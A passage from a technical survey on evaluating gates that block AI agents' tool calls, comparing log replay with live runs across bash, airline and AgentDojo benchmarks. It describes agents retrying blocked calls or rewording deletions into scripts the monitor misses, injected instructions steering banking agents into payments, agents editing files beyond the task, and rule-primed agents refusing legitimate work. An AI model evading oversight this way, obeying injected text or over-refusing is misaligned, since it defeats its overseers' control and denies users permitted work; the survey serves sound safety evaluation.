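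A tester can at least calculate how much the answer depends on this choice. In one of the bash logs, 3.9% of 1,000 runs were harmful under the replayed gate, and the gate stopped another 37.2% before any harm. If each stopped run later led to harm with probability p, the total share of harmful runs would be 0.039 + 0.372p, which stays under a 10% limit only if p is below about 0.16. For the company the formula is 0.010 + 0.135p, and the gate still reduces harm unless more than two thirds of the stopped runs later lead to harm. Zhao and colleagues declared that stops cause no later harm but did not test this.

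### When the harm happened

Even a log that meets all four conditions can't stand in for a live test if it leaves out when the harm occurred. In a small invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a run has four calls with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 ends the run before the third call executes. This prevents the harm if it comes from the fourth call, but is too late if it comes from the second. A log that records only the scores and the fact that the run was harmful would be the same in both cases.

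Collecting more runs does not help, because each new run has the same ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a log is sufficient for replay only if any two runs with identical entries contribute the same amounts to the first two terms of the sum. The two versions of the four-call run have identical entries but contribute 1 and 0, so the log is not sufficient.

The company has this problem with the 90 deletions its gate would block. If the log records only that each run was harmful, the damage in every run might have come before the block, perhaps from an earlier command that the gate allowed. The harm rate under the gate could then be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If the log also showed that the damage came from the blocked deletions, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1.7%. Without that information, it could only claim that the rate is below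 about 12%, which is no evidence that the gate reduces harm.

The loss was also large in the bash experiments. On a log of 300 runs, replay with the timing of each harm counted 12 runs as harmful, which gives a 95% upper limit of 0.064 on the probability of harm. Without the timing, up to 37 runs might have been harmful, and the upper limit rose to 0.159. On a second log, of 1,000 runs, the upper limit was 0.051 with the timing and 0.111 without it. For a stronger agent with 27 billion parameters, the log without timing was compatible with any harm rate from 18.9% to 33.1%, before allowing for sampling error.

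A tester can sometimes work out after a run when the harm happened. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated airline, where harm means a change to a booking that breaks the airline's written policy. The state of the booking database depends only on the calls the agent has executed, so they reran their checking program over the logged calls and found the moment of harm in all 1,200 runs. This would not work for a harm that depended on something outside the log, such as whether a customer had already read a message. The only logged field they found no use for in replay was the old gate's verdicts, because a tester can recompute them.

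Timing also matters when interpreting the ToolEmu comparison. The safety score in *SafeMCP* is one minus the share of runs that were both risky and unflagged by the guard. As written, the formula gives the same score to a guard that flags a run after the damage as to one that flags it before. The argument about prefixes is sound, but it supports a claim about prevented harm only if the guard flagged the run before the damage.

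### Replay against live runs

Zhao and colleagues compared replay with a live stopping gate in three settings. They set a margin of 3 percentage points in advance and counted the results as matching if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell inside it.

| Setting | Runs | Harm predicted by replay | Harm in live runs | Live minus replay, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, 14-billion-parameter agent | 1,000 logged, 1,000 live | 3.9% | 3.0% | −2.3 to +0.5 points |
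| Bash, 27-billion-parameter agent | 1,400 pairs | 23.0–23.3% | 22.4–22.6% | −2.1 to +0.9 points |
| Airline, 14-billion-parameter agent | 1,200 pairs | 46.3% | 46.2% | −2.0 to +1.8 points |

The second row gives ranges because a disk failure left a few outcomes unknown. All three settings count as matches. In the last two, the models' outputs varied between runs even with the same seed, so replay could not reproduce individual runs and had to predict the overall rate.

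The margin is wide, though. Harm in the airline was 51.2% without a gate, so the gate removed only about 5 points. An error of 3 points would be more than half of that reduction. The first row has a similar weakness because its margin is as large as the live harm rate.

Replay and live results must match mathematically if the conditions hold, so Zhao and colleagues describe these comparisons as implementation checks. They controlled the model, tools and prompt in the sandbox, and their live runs used the same declared cost of a stop as the replay. Their results are good evidence that the method and the software work, but a company has to establish for itself whether its tools and users stay the same for a month.

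Longer runs do not weaken the method. Every extra step gives the new gate another chance to depart from the log, but when a stopping gate departs, the run just ends. Zhao and colleagues took a log of 600 runs with a limit of 40 steps, cut the runs off at different lengths, and replayed the gate on each version. From 15 steps onwards, predicted harm stayed at 4.3%, or 6.7% if every unknown outcome was harmful. It may have stayed flat partly because many runs ended early. Only 240 of the 600 reached step 40, and another 151 hit a limit on text length. Zhao and colleagues had no live test of a stopping gate at 40 steps to check these predictions against.

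### Loosening a gate

Replay works for a stopping gate stricter than the one in place when the log was recorded, but not for a looser one. Suppose the company installs its stopping gate and collects 1,000 new runs, of which 10 are harmful and 135 end in a block. 45 of the blocks look like mistakes, so the developers write a looser gate that would allow those calls. Each of those 45 runs ends at the block, so the new log doesn't show what the agent would have done next under the looser gate. These runs belong to the "continue" group even though both gates are stopping gates. The open share is 4.5%, and harm under the looser gate could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%.

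Zhao and colleagues give an extreme case in which a gate that blocks every action is replaced by one that allows every action. An action does damage exactly when the agent's information is out of date, which the log does not record. The new gate would therefore allow damage 10% of the time if the information is out of date 10% of the time, and 90% of the time if it is out of date 90% of the time, but the old log would be the same in both cases. Recording the old gate's verdicts would add no information, since they were all blocks.

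So a company that starts with a strict gate can use its logs to keep tightening the gate, but not to find out whether relaxing it would be safe. Zhao and colleagues advise collecting the log under the most permissive gate that is safe, then replaying stricter gates on that log. For a coding agent with access to a production database, that probably means collecting the log in a sandbox. Where the possible damage is small, the company can record the gate's verdicts on real work without enforcing them, as Shan and colleagues did.

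### Logs made at random

Other fields have dealt with the missing outcomes by randomizing some of the logged decisions. The method, off-policy evaluation, uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed a form of replay for the Yahoo! front page. The site had about 20 candidate articles at any moment and, for some visitors, picked the featured one at random. To test a new selection rule, they went through about 40 million of these logged events and kept only those where the rule would have picked the article the visitor saw. The click rate among those events estimates the click rate the rule would get live. On each of ten days, the estimate was very close to the live figure.

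This method works only because the site chose articles at random. Had it shown sports stories mainly to sports fans, the events matching the rule "show everyone sports" would have come mainly from fans, and the estimate would have been too high. Random choice also leaves fewer events for testing each rule, because with 20 articles only about one event in 20 matches any given rule.

The logs in the bash experiments contain no such randomness, since their gate allowed every call. A gate that ends the run when it blocks a call doesn't need it, because the evaluator specifies what follows a stop instead of observing it. A company that wants to learn from its logs what agents do after a refusal, or after an action its present gate forbids, would need a gate that sometimes refuses or allows actions at random. Li and colleagues concede that fully random choices may be too much to ask where mistakes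 have serious consequences, and allowing an agent to delete protected tables at random is a clear example.

Agents also make many decisions in a row, whereas each visit to the news page counted as a separate event. If a gate allowed or refused each of 20 calls by coin toss, only about one run in a million would match a given rule on every call. If the gate randomised only the disputed kind of call, and that kind came up once in a typical run, about half the runs would match.

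## When the agent continues after a refusal, a log leaves the result open

When a retry gate blocks a call, the agent reads the refusal before choosing its next call. If the gate refuses to let the company's agent delete a protected table, the agent might give up, archive the table through an approved procedure, send the same command again, or write a script that deletes the table in a form the gate doesn't recognise. In the company's log, the deletion succeeded, so every later call came from an agent that had already deleted the table.

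The refusal may also be the agent's first sign that a gate exists, so it can affect the agent's later calls, including ones the gate would have allowed.

### What agents do after a refusal

Agents often repeat calls that a gate has blocked. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes a gate that answers a blocked call by suggesting a permitted one, reports that some agents repeat a blocked call, or try other blocked calls, until they run out of budget with the task unfinished. The gate's design can encourage this. DYNAGUARD, which *MENTOR* uses for comparison, has a judge that reads the calls that ran but not the ones it blocked, so an agent often makes the same call several times and gets the same explanation each time.

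The wording of a refusal also affects how many blocked calls an agent makes. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which studies gates verified with the proof assistant Lean, compared a bare refusal with one that gave the agent feedback. With bare refusals, a model of 2 billion parameters made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. With feedback, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 with feedback.

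Sometimes an agent could make a refused call acceptable by first looking up the user or getting a confirmation. Agents did this and then reissued the call for 5.5% of refused actions after a bare refusal, and for 9.1% when the refusal included feedback. These shares are low partly because some refused actions probably had no requirement the agent could meet. The outcome after a block still clearly depends on the model and the message as well as on the gate's verdicts.

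### Two systems with the same log

Ray proves that this missing information can change the answer (Proposition 2 of the paper). The proof uses two invented systems, A and B, with these properties:

1. A run has two steps. At each step the agent proposes one action, which either complies with the policy or breaks it, and the gate allows or blocks it.
2. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so the gate cannot tell violations from complying actions.
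3. In both systems, the first proposal is a violation with probability q, which is strictly between 0 and 1.
4. In both systems, if the first proposal goes through, the second one complies.
5. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the second one complies in system A. In system B, it is a violation with probability p, also strictly between 0 and 1.

Without a gate there are no blocks, so the two systems produce the same logs. A share q of runs contains a violation at the first step, and no run contains one at the second. The judge's scores are also identical, so its error rates match at every threshold.

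Now suppose a developer wants a gate that lets no violation through and blocks as few complying actions as possible. The first proposal might be a violation and the score gives no hint, so the gate has to block it every time. In a share 1 − q of runs, this blocks a complying action. In system A the gate can then allow the second proposal. In system B the second proposal might also be a violation, so the gate has to block that too, which adds another 1 − p complying actions on average. If F(0) is the minimum expected number of complying actions blocked per run at zero harm, then:

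F_A(0) = 1 − q

F_B(0) = (1 − q) + (1 − p)

System A needs one block per run and system B needs two. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the minimum number of complying actions blocked is 0.9 per run in A and 1.4 in B.

In the same pair of systems, a gate that blocks the first proposal and allows the second removes all harm in system A but increases it in system B. The share of system B's runs that end in a violation rises from 10% without the gate to 50% with it, even though q and p are the same in both systems.

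Corollary 2 follows directly. If a class of possible systems includes both A and B, no method that uses only ungated runs and judge scores can find F(0) for every system in the class. A and B produce the same data, so the method can't distinguish them, but their values of F(0) differ by 1 − p. Since F(0) is one point on the trade-off between harm and blocked work, the method can't recover the whole trade-off either.

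The corollary concerns what ungated data can identify across a class of systems. It does not imply that real agents behave like system B, and it does not apply to a tester who has good independent grounds for excluding B. The data may still narrow the answer to a range.

The proof needs only a single pair, so it holds even though a judge that gives everything the same score is unrealistic. Ray also works through a model with an informative judge and a known response to blocking. The first proposal gets a high score in 40% of runs, and 80% of those proposals are violations. It gets a low score in the other 60%, and 20% of those are violations. If the gate allows the proposal, the run ends. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes one more proposal. This second proposal always gets the low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time when the first scored high and 2% of the time when the first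 scored low.

If a gate blocks only high scores, low-scoring first proposals cause harm in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of runs. Retries after a block cause harm in another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The total is 36%, not far below the 44% without a gate. A tester who assumed that each block ended the run would have predicted 12%.

Because the agent's response to a refusal is known here, Ray can calculate the best gate for any limit on harm. A gate that remembers what it blocked can meet a 5% limit while blocking an average of 0.551 complying actions per run. A gate that uses only the current score and step number must block 0.863.

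### The company's log with a retry gate

The company does not know how its agent responds to refusals. If it installs its gate as a retry gate, it can still tell from the log how the 865 runs without a block would end, including the ten with a missed deletion. It can't tell how the other 135 would end, because in each the agent would continue after a refusal.

If all 135 interrupted runs end safely, harm occurs in 10 of 1,000 runs, or 1.0%. If all 135 end in harm, it occurs in 145, or 14.5%. The harm rate without a gate was 10%, which lies between these two figures, so we can't tell from the log whether the retry gate helps. The upper figure includes the 45 clean runs that the gate would interrupt by mistake, because a refusal could lead the agent to do something harmful instead. For example, an agent trying to free disk space might be refused permission to drop its own temporary table and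 then delete a protected one.

More logs of the same kind do not narrow this range. With 1,000 runs, sampling error widens it to roughly 0.5% to 16.5%, using a one-sided 95% limit at each end. With 100,000 runs in the same proportions, the range would still be about 0.95% to 14.7%. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how often the gate would refuse a call, but none of them contains a refusal. For the same reason, a better judge of the logged calls wouldn't help either.

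The range narrows only if the company adds an assumption about the 135 blocked runs, or evidence from elsewhere.

| Assumption about what follows a refusal | Harm under the retry gate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% to 14.5% |
| A refusal never leads to harm in a run that would have been clean | 1.0% to 10.0% |
| The agent makes at most two more harmful attempts, and the gate misses each with probability at most 10% | 1.0% to 3.6% |
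| The agent always gives up or continues safely | 1.0% |

The chance that at least one of two attempts gets through is at most 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Since 13.5% of runs have a block, this adds at most 2.6 points to the 1.0%, which gives the upper limit of 3.6%.

To narrow the range, the company needs both a limit on retries and a bound on how often the gate misses one, because even the first retry may succeed. The gate's measured miss rate of 10% is a poor guide to that bound because it comes from first attempts. An agent that retries has just had the obvious version rejected, so it may switch to a form that the gate misses much more often. The company could write many reworded deletions and run them through the gate as a frozen test, but the results would support the bound only to the extent that the rewordings resemble what the agent would try.

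### Two retry gates in a sandbox

Zhao and colleagues compared ranges of this kind with live results. They recorded 7,200 runs of their 27-billion-parameter agent in the bash sandbox, with a gate that allowed every call. They considered two retry gates that use the same monitor and allow two retries. Gate 1 blocks only the most suspicious calls and would have intervened in 14% of the logged runs. Gate 2 has a lower threshold and would have intervened in 41%.

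Based on the log alone, the harm rate could be from 24.4% to 34.5% of runs under gate 1 and from 10.0% to 45.1% under gate 2. In live runs, it was 28.8% under gate 1 and 16.5% under gate 2.

The log for gate 2 is consistent both with an agent that breaks the rules whenever a refusal leaves it another step and with one that halts after every refusal. The first agent gives the upper end of the range. The gate blocks nothing in 4,271 of the 7,200 runs, and 387 of those are harmful. It blocks something in the other 2,929. In 69 of these, the first block comes at the last step with no harm before it, so the agent has no step left to do harm. The worst case is therefore 387 + 2,929 − 69 = 3,247 harmful runs, or 45.1%. With the agent that halts, only the 387 runs and those in which harm came before the first block are harmful, which gives the lower end of 10.0%.

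Gate 2 has both the wider range and the lower live harm. A stricter retry gate interrupts more runs, which gives it more chances to prevent harm but also means the log leaves the outcomes of more runs unknown. A tester who chose the gate with the narrower range would have picked the one with more live harm.

Longer runs also widen the range, although they did not weaken replay for a stopping gate. On the log with the 40-step limit, Zhao and colleagues found that the range for a retry gate was 1.8% to 3.0% when they cut every run off after one step, and 4.3% to 47.3% with the full 40-step limit.

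### Three shortcuts

A tester who wants a single number from the log has to fill in what the agent does after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- **Count a refusal as a stop.** The run ends at the first block, with whatever harm it had already done.
- **Ignore the gate.** The run keeps its logged outcome, as if the gate had allowed everything.
- **Skip blocked calls.** The blocked calls disappear from the run, and the rest of the log stays as it was.

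| | Harm under gate 1 | Harm under gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count a refusal as a stop | 24.45% | 10.0% |
| Ignore the gate | 34.45% | 34.45% |
| Skip blocked calls | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

All three methods missed the live figures by more than the 1.5-point margin that Zhao and colleagues had set. Counting refusals as stops always gives the lower end of the range, because it assumes that no agent does harm after a refusal. Ignoring the gate was worst for gate 2, where it was off by almost 18 points. Skipping blocked calls came closest, but it produces runs that could not have happened. For example, it can block an agent's fourth call but keep a fifth call that uses the fourth's output.

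Errors of this size can change a decision. Zhao and colleagues set a rule in advance that a gate would be approved only if harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%, using 95% confidence limits for both. On the live runs, gate 1 fails this rule and gate 2 passes it.

Counting refusals as stops reverses both decisions if the tester ignores the confidence limits. Estimated harm under gate 1 is then 24.45%, just below the ceiling, so the tester approves a gate whose live harm was 28.8%. The tester also rejects gate 2, because every interrupted run counts as a failed task and estimated success is only 33.4%. With the confidence limits, the tester approves neither gate, but gate 1 fails only narrowly, with an upper limit on harm of about 25.3%. Zhao and colleagues made the comparison without confidence limits after they had seen the results, so it illustrates a possible mistake and doesn't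 estimate how common that mistake is.

Skipping blocked calls leads to the right decision on both gates, but this depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling had been 30%, gate 1 would have met it in the live runs, where the upper limit was about 29.7%, but not with blocked calls skipped, where it was 31.1%.

In the company's log, the tester gets 1% by counting refusals as stops, 10% by ignoring the gate, and 1% by skipping blocked calls. Skipping blocked calls gives a low figure because each harmful run contains only one deletion, and removing it leaves a clean run. The two matching figures are not evidence that 1% is right, because both shortcuts assume that the agent does not try again.

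### Are refusals usually harmless?

A developer might reply that the top of the range is far-fetched because agents usually respond sensibly to a refusal. Anthropic claims this for Claude Code. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar gate, says that in most blocked cases the agent can use the classifier's explanation to continue in a safer, narrower way. About 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once.

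These statements are plausible, but an interruption rate does not measure harm. If the agent reaches the forbidden result by a route the classifier misses, the user isn't interrupted either. The 7% is also a share of all chats, including those where the classifier blocked nothing.

One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments supports the reply. They ran the 14-billion-parameter agent behind a retry gate in the bash sandbox 1,200 times. From the log alone, the harm rate could have been anywhere from 2.3% to 42.2%, and the live rate was 3.0%. Refusals had led to very little harm, so counting them as stops would have been nearly right.

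But this result did not hold for the stronger agent. The 14-billion-parameter agent's live harm was only about 2% of the way up its range, while the 27-billion-parameter agent's was 19% of the way up under gate 2 and 43% under gate 1. These two gates were tested with the same agent, monitor and tasks, so a finding about one gate may not hold for another even when the agent is the same. The results may have differed because gate 1 intervened only when the agent was already set on something clearly forbidden, while gate 2 also interrupted many runs that would have ended safely anyway.

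In the simulated airline, retries undid most of the gate's benefit. The stopping gate reduced harm by about 5 percentage points, while the live retry gate reduced it by only about 1.4 points, to 49.8%. The 1.4-point reduction is small relative to the sampling error, but these figures give no evidence that refusals were harmless there.

How often blocked runs must end safely depends on what the company is deciding. Its formula for harm after a stop, 0.010 + 0.135r, still applies, with r now the share of the 135 blocked runs that end in harm after a refusal. The gate helps as long as r is below two thirds, which would easily be true if refusals were "usually harmless." If the company needs harm below 2%, r must be below 7.4%, so about 93 of every 100 blocked runs have to end without harm.

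To support such a claim, a tester needs a random sample of blocked runs in which the agent received the refusal and continued to the end. The model, tasks and refusal wording should match those in planned use. Someone also has to judge, without relying on the gate's verdicts, whether harm occurred, since the harmful retries that matter are the ones the gate allowed. A small sample can be enough. If 40 such runs contained no harm, the 95% upper limit on r would be 7.2%, low enough to support the company's 2% target if the company takes the shares in its log as exact.

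### Logs that already contain refusals

A company that already uses a retry gate has a more informative log. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 runs behind that gate and then edits one rule, and replay shows that the edited gate would decide differently in 15 runs. The other 985 would go the same way as before, including any refusals and retries, so the result is open in 1.5% of runs, compared with 13.5% when the company replayed its first retry gate on an ungated log. This works only if the refusal text stays the same, because the agent reads it.

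For larger changes, Zhao and colleagues state a support condition. Anything the new gate would cause the agent, or any other part of the system that the change leaves in place, to read must have had some chance of occurring at the same point under the old gate. The log must also record what those parts read, what the new gate reads and whatever determines the loss. If all this holds, the tester can calculate harm under the new gate by combining the logged probabilities step by step. This method is the g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986 for studies of mortality.

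The condition can hold even if the new gate disagrees with the old one in every run. Zhao and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, restated here in terms of gates. An old gate allows or refuses each call according to a recorded coin toss, and the new gate does the opposite. Harm follows 75% of allowed calls and 25% of refused ones, whatever the coin showed. No logged run matches the new gate, but the log contains many allowed and many refused calls. Harm under the new gate is therefore half of 75% plus half of 25%, or 50%.

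An ungated log cannot establish what an agent would do after reading a retry gate's refusal, because the log contains no refusals. A log from an existing retry gate can have the same limitation. If the old gate always allowed a certain kind of call, its log has no refusals of that kind, so it cannot establish how those runs would end under a stricter gate that refuses such calls.

Exact matches are also rare, because an agent reads thousands of words of context that seldom recur. A tester would have to group similar situations, such as all runs in which the gate refused a table deletion with the same message, and assume the agent's response depends only on the group. Zhao and colleagues note that logs alone can't confirm this assumption, and they did not test the method on real agents.

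Randomly refusing some of the disputed calls would supply the missing cases for stricter gates, but not for looser ones. An unnecessary refusal usually wastes only some work.

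## What live runs measure, and how they mislead

In a live run, the agent reads the gate's refusal and chooses its next call, so the tester can see how the agent responds to a refusal, which a log recorded without a gate can't show. Testers count four things. An attempted violation is a proposed action that breaks the policy, whether or not it runs. A block is a refusal by the gate, right or wrong. Executed harm is damage that reaches the environment. A completed task is one whose goal the agent met, which a program usually judges by inspecting the final state.

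Suppose the company's agent tries to delete a protected table and the gate blocks the command. The agent repeats the command and is blocked again. It then writes a script that deletes the table, and the gate allows the script. The run contains three attempted violations, of which two were blocked and one did harm. If the user had asked for more disk space, the run may also count as a completed task. Reporting only the blocks would make the gate look successful.

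### Blocked attempts and fewer attempts

A gate can prevent harm even if the agent attempts as many violations as before. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a program that turns a written policy into a gate made of fixed rules. They tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They paired each of 16 user tasks with each of 9 attacker goals and ran every pair twice with the gate and twice without, for 288 runs in each condition.

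| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent attempted the attacker's call | 142 | 122 |
| Runs in which the gate refused that call | – | 122 |
| Runs in which the attacker reached the goal | 134 | 0 |

The agent attempted the attacker's call in 49% of runs without the gate and 42% with it, so almost all of the improvement came from blocking. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the attack to claim that the account holder had approved the payment, attempts rose slightly, from 55 to 61 of 144 runs, and the gate blocked every one.

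Harm can also fall because the agent attempts fewer harmful actions. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents, such as not weakening a failing test. Their system puts the relevant rules into the agent's context but intercepts nothing, so it is not a gate. They ran Claude Code on each of 100 other tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Each task included a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with an abnormal action, such as editing files outside the task, was 69.0% without the rules and 26.7% with them.

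Nothing could block the agent, so this drop reflects a change in its own behavior. The agent also became too cautious, refusing or abandoning legitimate work in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules and in none without them. Even so, the share of runs in which it did everything right rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The three people who judged every run could see from the record which runs had the rules, so their expectations may have influenced the figures.

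The difference matters when a safeguard fails. If a payment bypasses the gate in the banking tasks, the agent is still about as likely to attempt it as it was before the gate was added. Dai and Wang's rules don't depend on intercepting calls, but nothing stops the agent when it ignores them.

### What the scores leave out

The banking agent made some payments prompted by the attacker even though the attack success rate was zero. In 8 of the 288 gated runs, it answered an injected request by paying someone already in the account's history, which the policy allows. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent instead, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250. Of that, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The benchmark counted none of these runs as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker's account.

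A violation rate can mislead if it counts only executed changes. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on the simulated airline that Reddy and colleagues used. Without the gate, 234 of the agent's 353 executed changes (66.3%) broke the policy. With it, 3 of 116 (2.6%) did. The second rate leaves out another 226 calls that the gate refused. If all of them were attempted changes, the agent attempted 342 in total, almost as many as without the gate.

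A low violation rate also doesn't show that any work got done. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted safe completions, runs that completed the task without breaking the policy. These rose from 32.4% to 47.6% on the airline tasks. In the benchmark's simulated shop, all completions fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, while safe completions rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. But the shop's gain in safe completions shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7 if the tester reads one clause less strictly, letting a customer's single "yes" cover several announced changes.

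An agent can complete a task without changing anything. With Llama-3.3-70B as the airline agent, the gate let through only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet the agent completed its task in 117 runs. At least 89 of those successes therefore involved no change to a booking. The right outcome in such tasks is to leave the database unchanged, for example because the customer has no right to a refund, so an agent could also complete them behind a gate that blocked every change. A tester can keep these successes from hiding a gate that blocks too much by reporting separate success rates for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't.

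The scoring program can also count a refused call as an executed one. The airline benchmark scores a run by repeating the agent's calls in a fresh copy of the airline, which has no gate. A cancellation that the gate refused could go through in that copy and make the final state look wrong. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by deleting refused calls from the record before scoring.

Their results also show that overall success can rise even when one gate is usually wrong. With four gates in place, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 runs on the 50 airline tasks, up from 74. But when they checked the gates' blocks against the benchmark's reference solutions, they found that 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were mistakes. The cancellation gate made no mistakes in 161 blocks and accounted for most of the gain. A frozen test of each gate would have revealed this difference without any live runs.

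### What one gate cost

Ray ran a small, 7-billion-parameter open model through 949 AgentDojo episodes covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. Every episode contained a hidden attack. Ray repeated the set with two gates, one using a 3-billion-parameter judge and the other a 7-billion-parameter judge. Each gate dropped any call that its judge scored above a threshold.

| | No gate | 7-billion judge | 3-billion judge |
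|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Share of calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Task success | 0.254 | 0.243 | 0.180 |

The smaller judge stopped over 90% of the successful attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of everything the agent tried to do. The larger judge interfered much less, and its effect on attacks across the suites was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.09).

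The tasks where a gate lowered success were often not the ones where it stopped attacks. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the smaller judge blocked 85% of calls and task success fell from 0.264 to 0.163. Including these episodes also makes the attack success rate look low. The 45 successful attacks are 4.7% of all 949 episodes, but 11.6% of the 389 outside office work.

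A gate that blocks 78% of calls would probably stop many attacks even if it chose the calls at random. Live runs with a random gate that blocks at the same rate would show how much the judge's choices contribute.

### The same runs twice

To see which episodes changed, Ray reran those 389 episodes and matched each gated run with the ungated run on the same task and attack. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 pairs and only with the gate in 5. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the counts were 29 and 22.

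If a gate made no difference, the pairs that disagree should split about evenly. A split of 34 to 5 is far too uneven to be due to chance (p = 0.0000024), so the smaller judge did reduce attacks. A split of 29 to 22 could easily happen by chance.

Ray also draws the stronger conclusion from the counts of 5 and 22 that blocking pushed the agent onto a path where a different attack succeeded. That would be a real case of the feedback that Ray's proposition about logs assumes. It may have happened, but the counts are not enough to show it, because the same episode could end differently when run again with the same gate.

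Both the agent and the judges ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token. In principle this makes a run repeatable, but results on Ray's server varied. Between the original runs and the reruns, successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 without a gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the 3-billion-parameter judge. So at least five gated episodes switched to a successful attack with the same gate in place, which equals the number of attacks that supposedly show the gate's side effects.

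The travel tasks give even clearer evidence. There the 7-billion-parameter judge never scored a call high enough to block it, so the "gated" runs were in effect a second set of ungated ones. Completed tasks still fell from 15 to 13, and successful attacks rose from 8 to 9 of 140, so at least one attack succeeded only in the gated runs.

A tester can measure this noise by running the ungated agent twice on the same cases and comparing the results pair by pair. If the two runs disagreed in 50 of 389 pairs, about 25 in each direction, noise would be enough to explain the 22 attacks that appeared only with the 7-billion-parameter judge. Ray's paired counts only compare gated runs with ungated ones, so they can't separate attacks caused by a gate from those due to noise.

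Other live tests show similar variation. In the 24 airline tasks where none of Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked a call, successes went from 56 to 62 of 120. In Yu and colleagues' 48 banking runs without an attack, completed tasks fell from 38 to 34 with the gate. The gate refused only three times, and part of the drop came from runs in which it refused nothing.

### More runs or more tasks

Repeating the same tasks reduces this noise, but only up to a point. In Reddy and colleagues' first experiment, with five runs per task in each condition, success rose by 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). They then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task in each condition and found a gain of 12.3 points, with an interval just as wide (4.1 to 21.3).

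The close match is good evidence that the gain on these tasks is real. But three times as many runs did not narrow the interval. The interval comes from resampling whole tasks, so it mostly reflects how much the gates' effect differs from one task to another, and narrowing it would require more tasks.

The choice of tasks can also change the result by more than the noise does. On eight tasks selected because they often led to policy violations, the same runs showed a gain of 30.0 points. Reddy and colleagues rightly use the smaller figure as their main result. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on one fixed set of tasks, so the replication does not show how well the gates would do on new tasks.

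The average success rate also doesn't show how unreliable the agent is on individual tasks. Without gates, the agent succeeded in 29.6% of runs but completed 8% of tasks in all five attempts. With the gates, it completed 26% in all five. This gain in consistency may matter more than the change in the average to an operator who gets only one attempt at each customer request.

### Do offline scores predict live results?

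Ray ran three of the judges from the static test as live gates. The table compares each judge's AUC, which measures how well it ranks violations above harmless items, with its live results.

| Judge | Banking: AUC | Banking: calls blocked | Banking: successful attacks (of 144) | Slack: AUC | Slack: calls blocked | Slack: successful attacks (of 105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 0% | 12 | – | 0% | 25 |
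| 3 billion | 0.73 | 91% | 0 | 0.44 | 60% | 3 |
| 7 billion | 0.86 | 32% | 10 | 0.82 | 35% | 11 |
| 9 billion | 0.92 | up to 35% | 9 at the strictest setting | 0.84 | at most 3% | 20 to 28 |

The judge with the worst static score stopped the most attacks in both suites. On Slack, its AUC was below 0.5, meaning it ranked violations worse than guessing would, but only 3 attacks got through because its threshold made it block most calls. An AUC without a threshold is therefore a poor guide to live performance. The result does not show that better judges make worse gates, since the static scores come from short instructions instead of real tool calls and rest on only 9 attacker goals for banking and 5 for Slack.

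*OSGuard* tested four guards on 324 recorded actions, and the best of them, which uses Gemini 3 Pro, classified 79.9% correctly. The study then ran this guard with an agent on 45 computer tasks, each with a safe route and a tempting unsafe one. Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guard halted the other two.

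The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted two others, one that had been unsafe and one that had been safe. Repeating the 45 runs without the guard might also change three of them, so there is no good evidence that this guard helped.

The guard's average offline score hid its weakness on risky tasks. The guard was right about all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but only half of the 58 actions from the risky tasks used in the live test. A tester who looked only at those 58 actions would have expected much less from it. The researchers ran no other guard live, so their results can't show whether the offline ranking would have held.

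Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, trained a small model, PolicyGuard-4B, to judge whether a web agent's recorded actions break a stated policy. It matched the labels on 90.1% of unseen examples. That is about as high as could be expected, since people who relabelled a sample agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time. When the model ran as a live gate, the share of tasks completed without breaking the policy rose from 10.20% to 16.33%.

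Those percentages fit 5 and 8 successes in 49 runs, or multiples of those numbers, so the gain may come from just three runs. The offline and live figures also measure different abilities, because the offline model judged complete records, whereas a live gate has to decide before each action runs. If the agent can't complete most of its tasks, the live figure will stay low however accurate the gate is. Wen and colleagues' 90.1% is therefore almost no help in predicting the size of the live improvement.

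Replay can also make a gate look worse than it is. Yu and colleagues replayed their airline rules on the ungated agent's successful runs and found that the rules would have refused 31 of the 43 flight changes. In live runs, however, task success went from 39.2% without the gate to 47.6% with it (95% interval for the change, −1.2 to +18.0 points).

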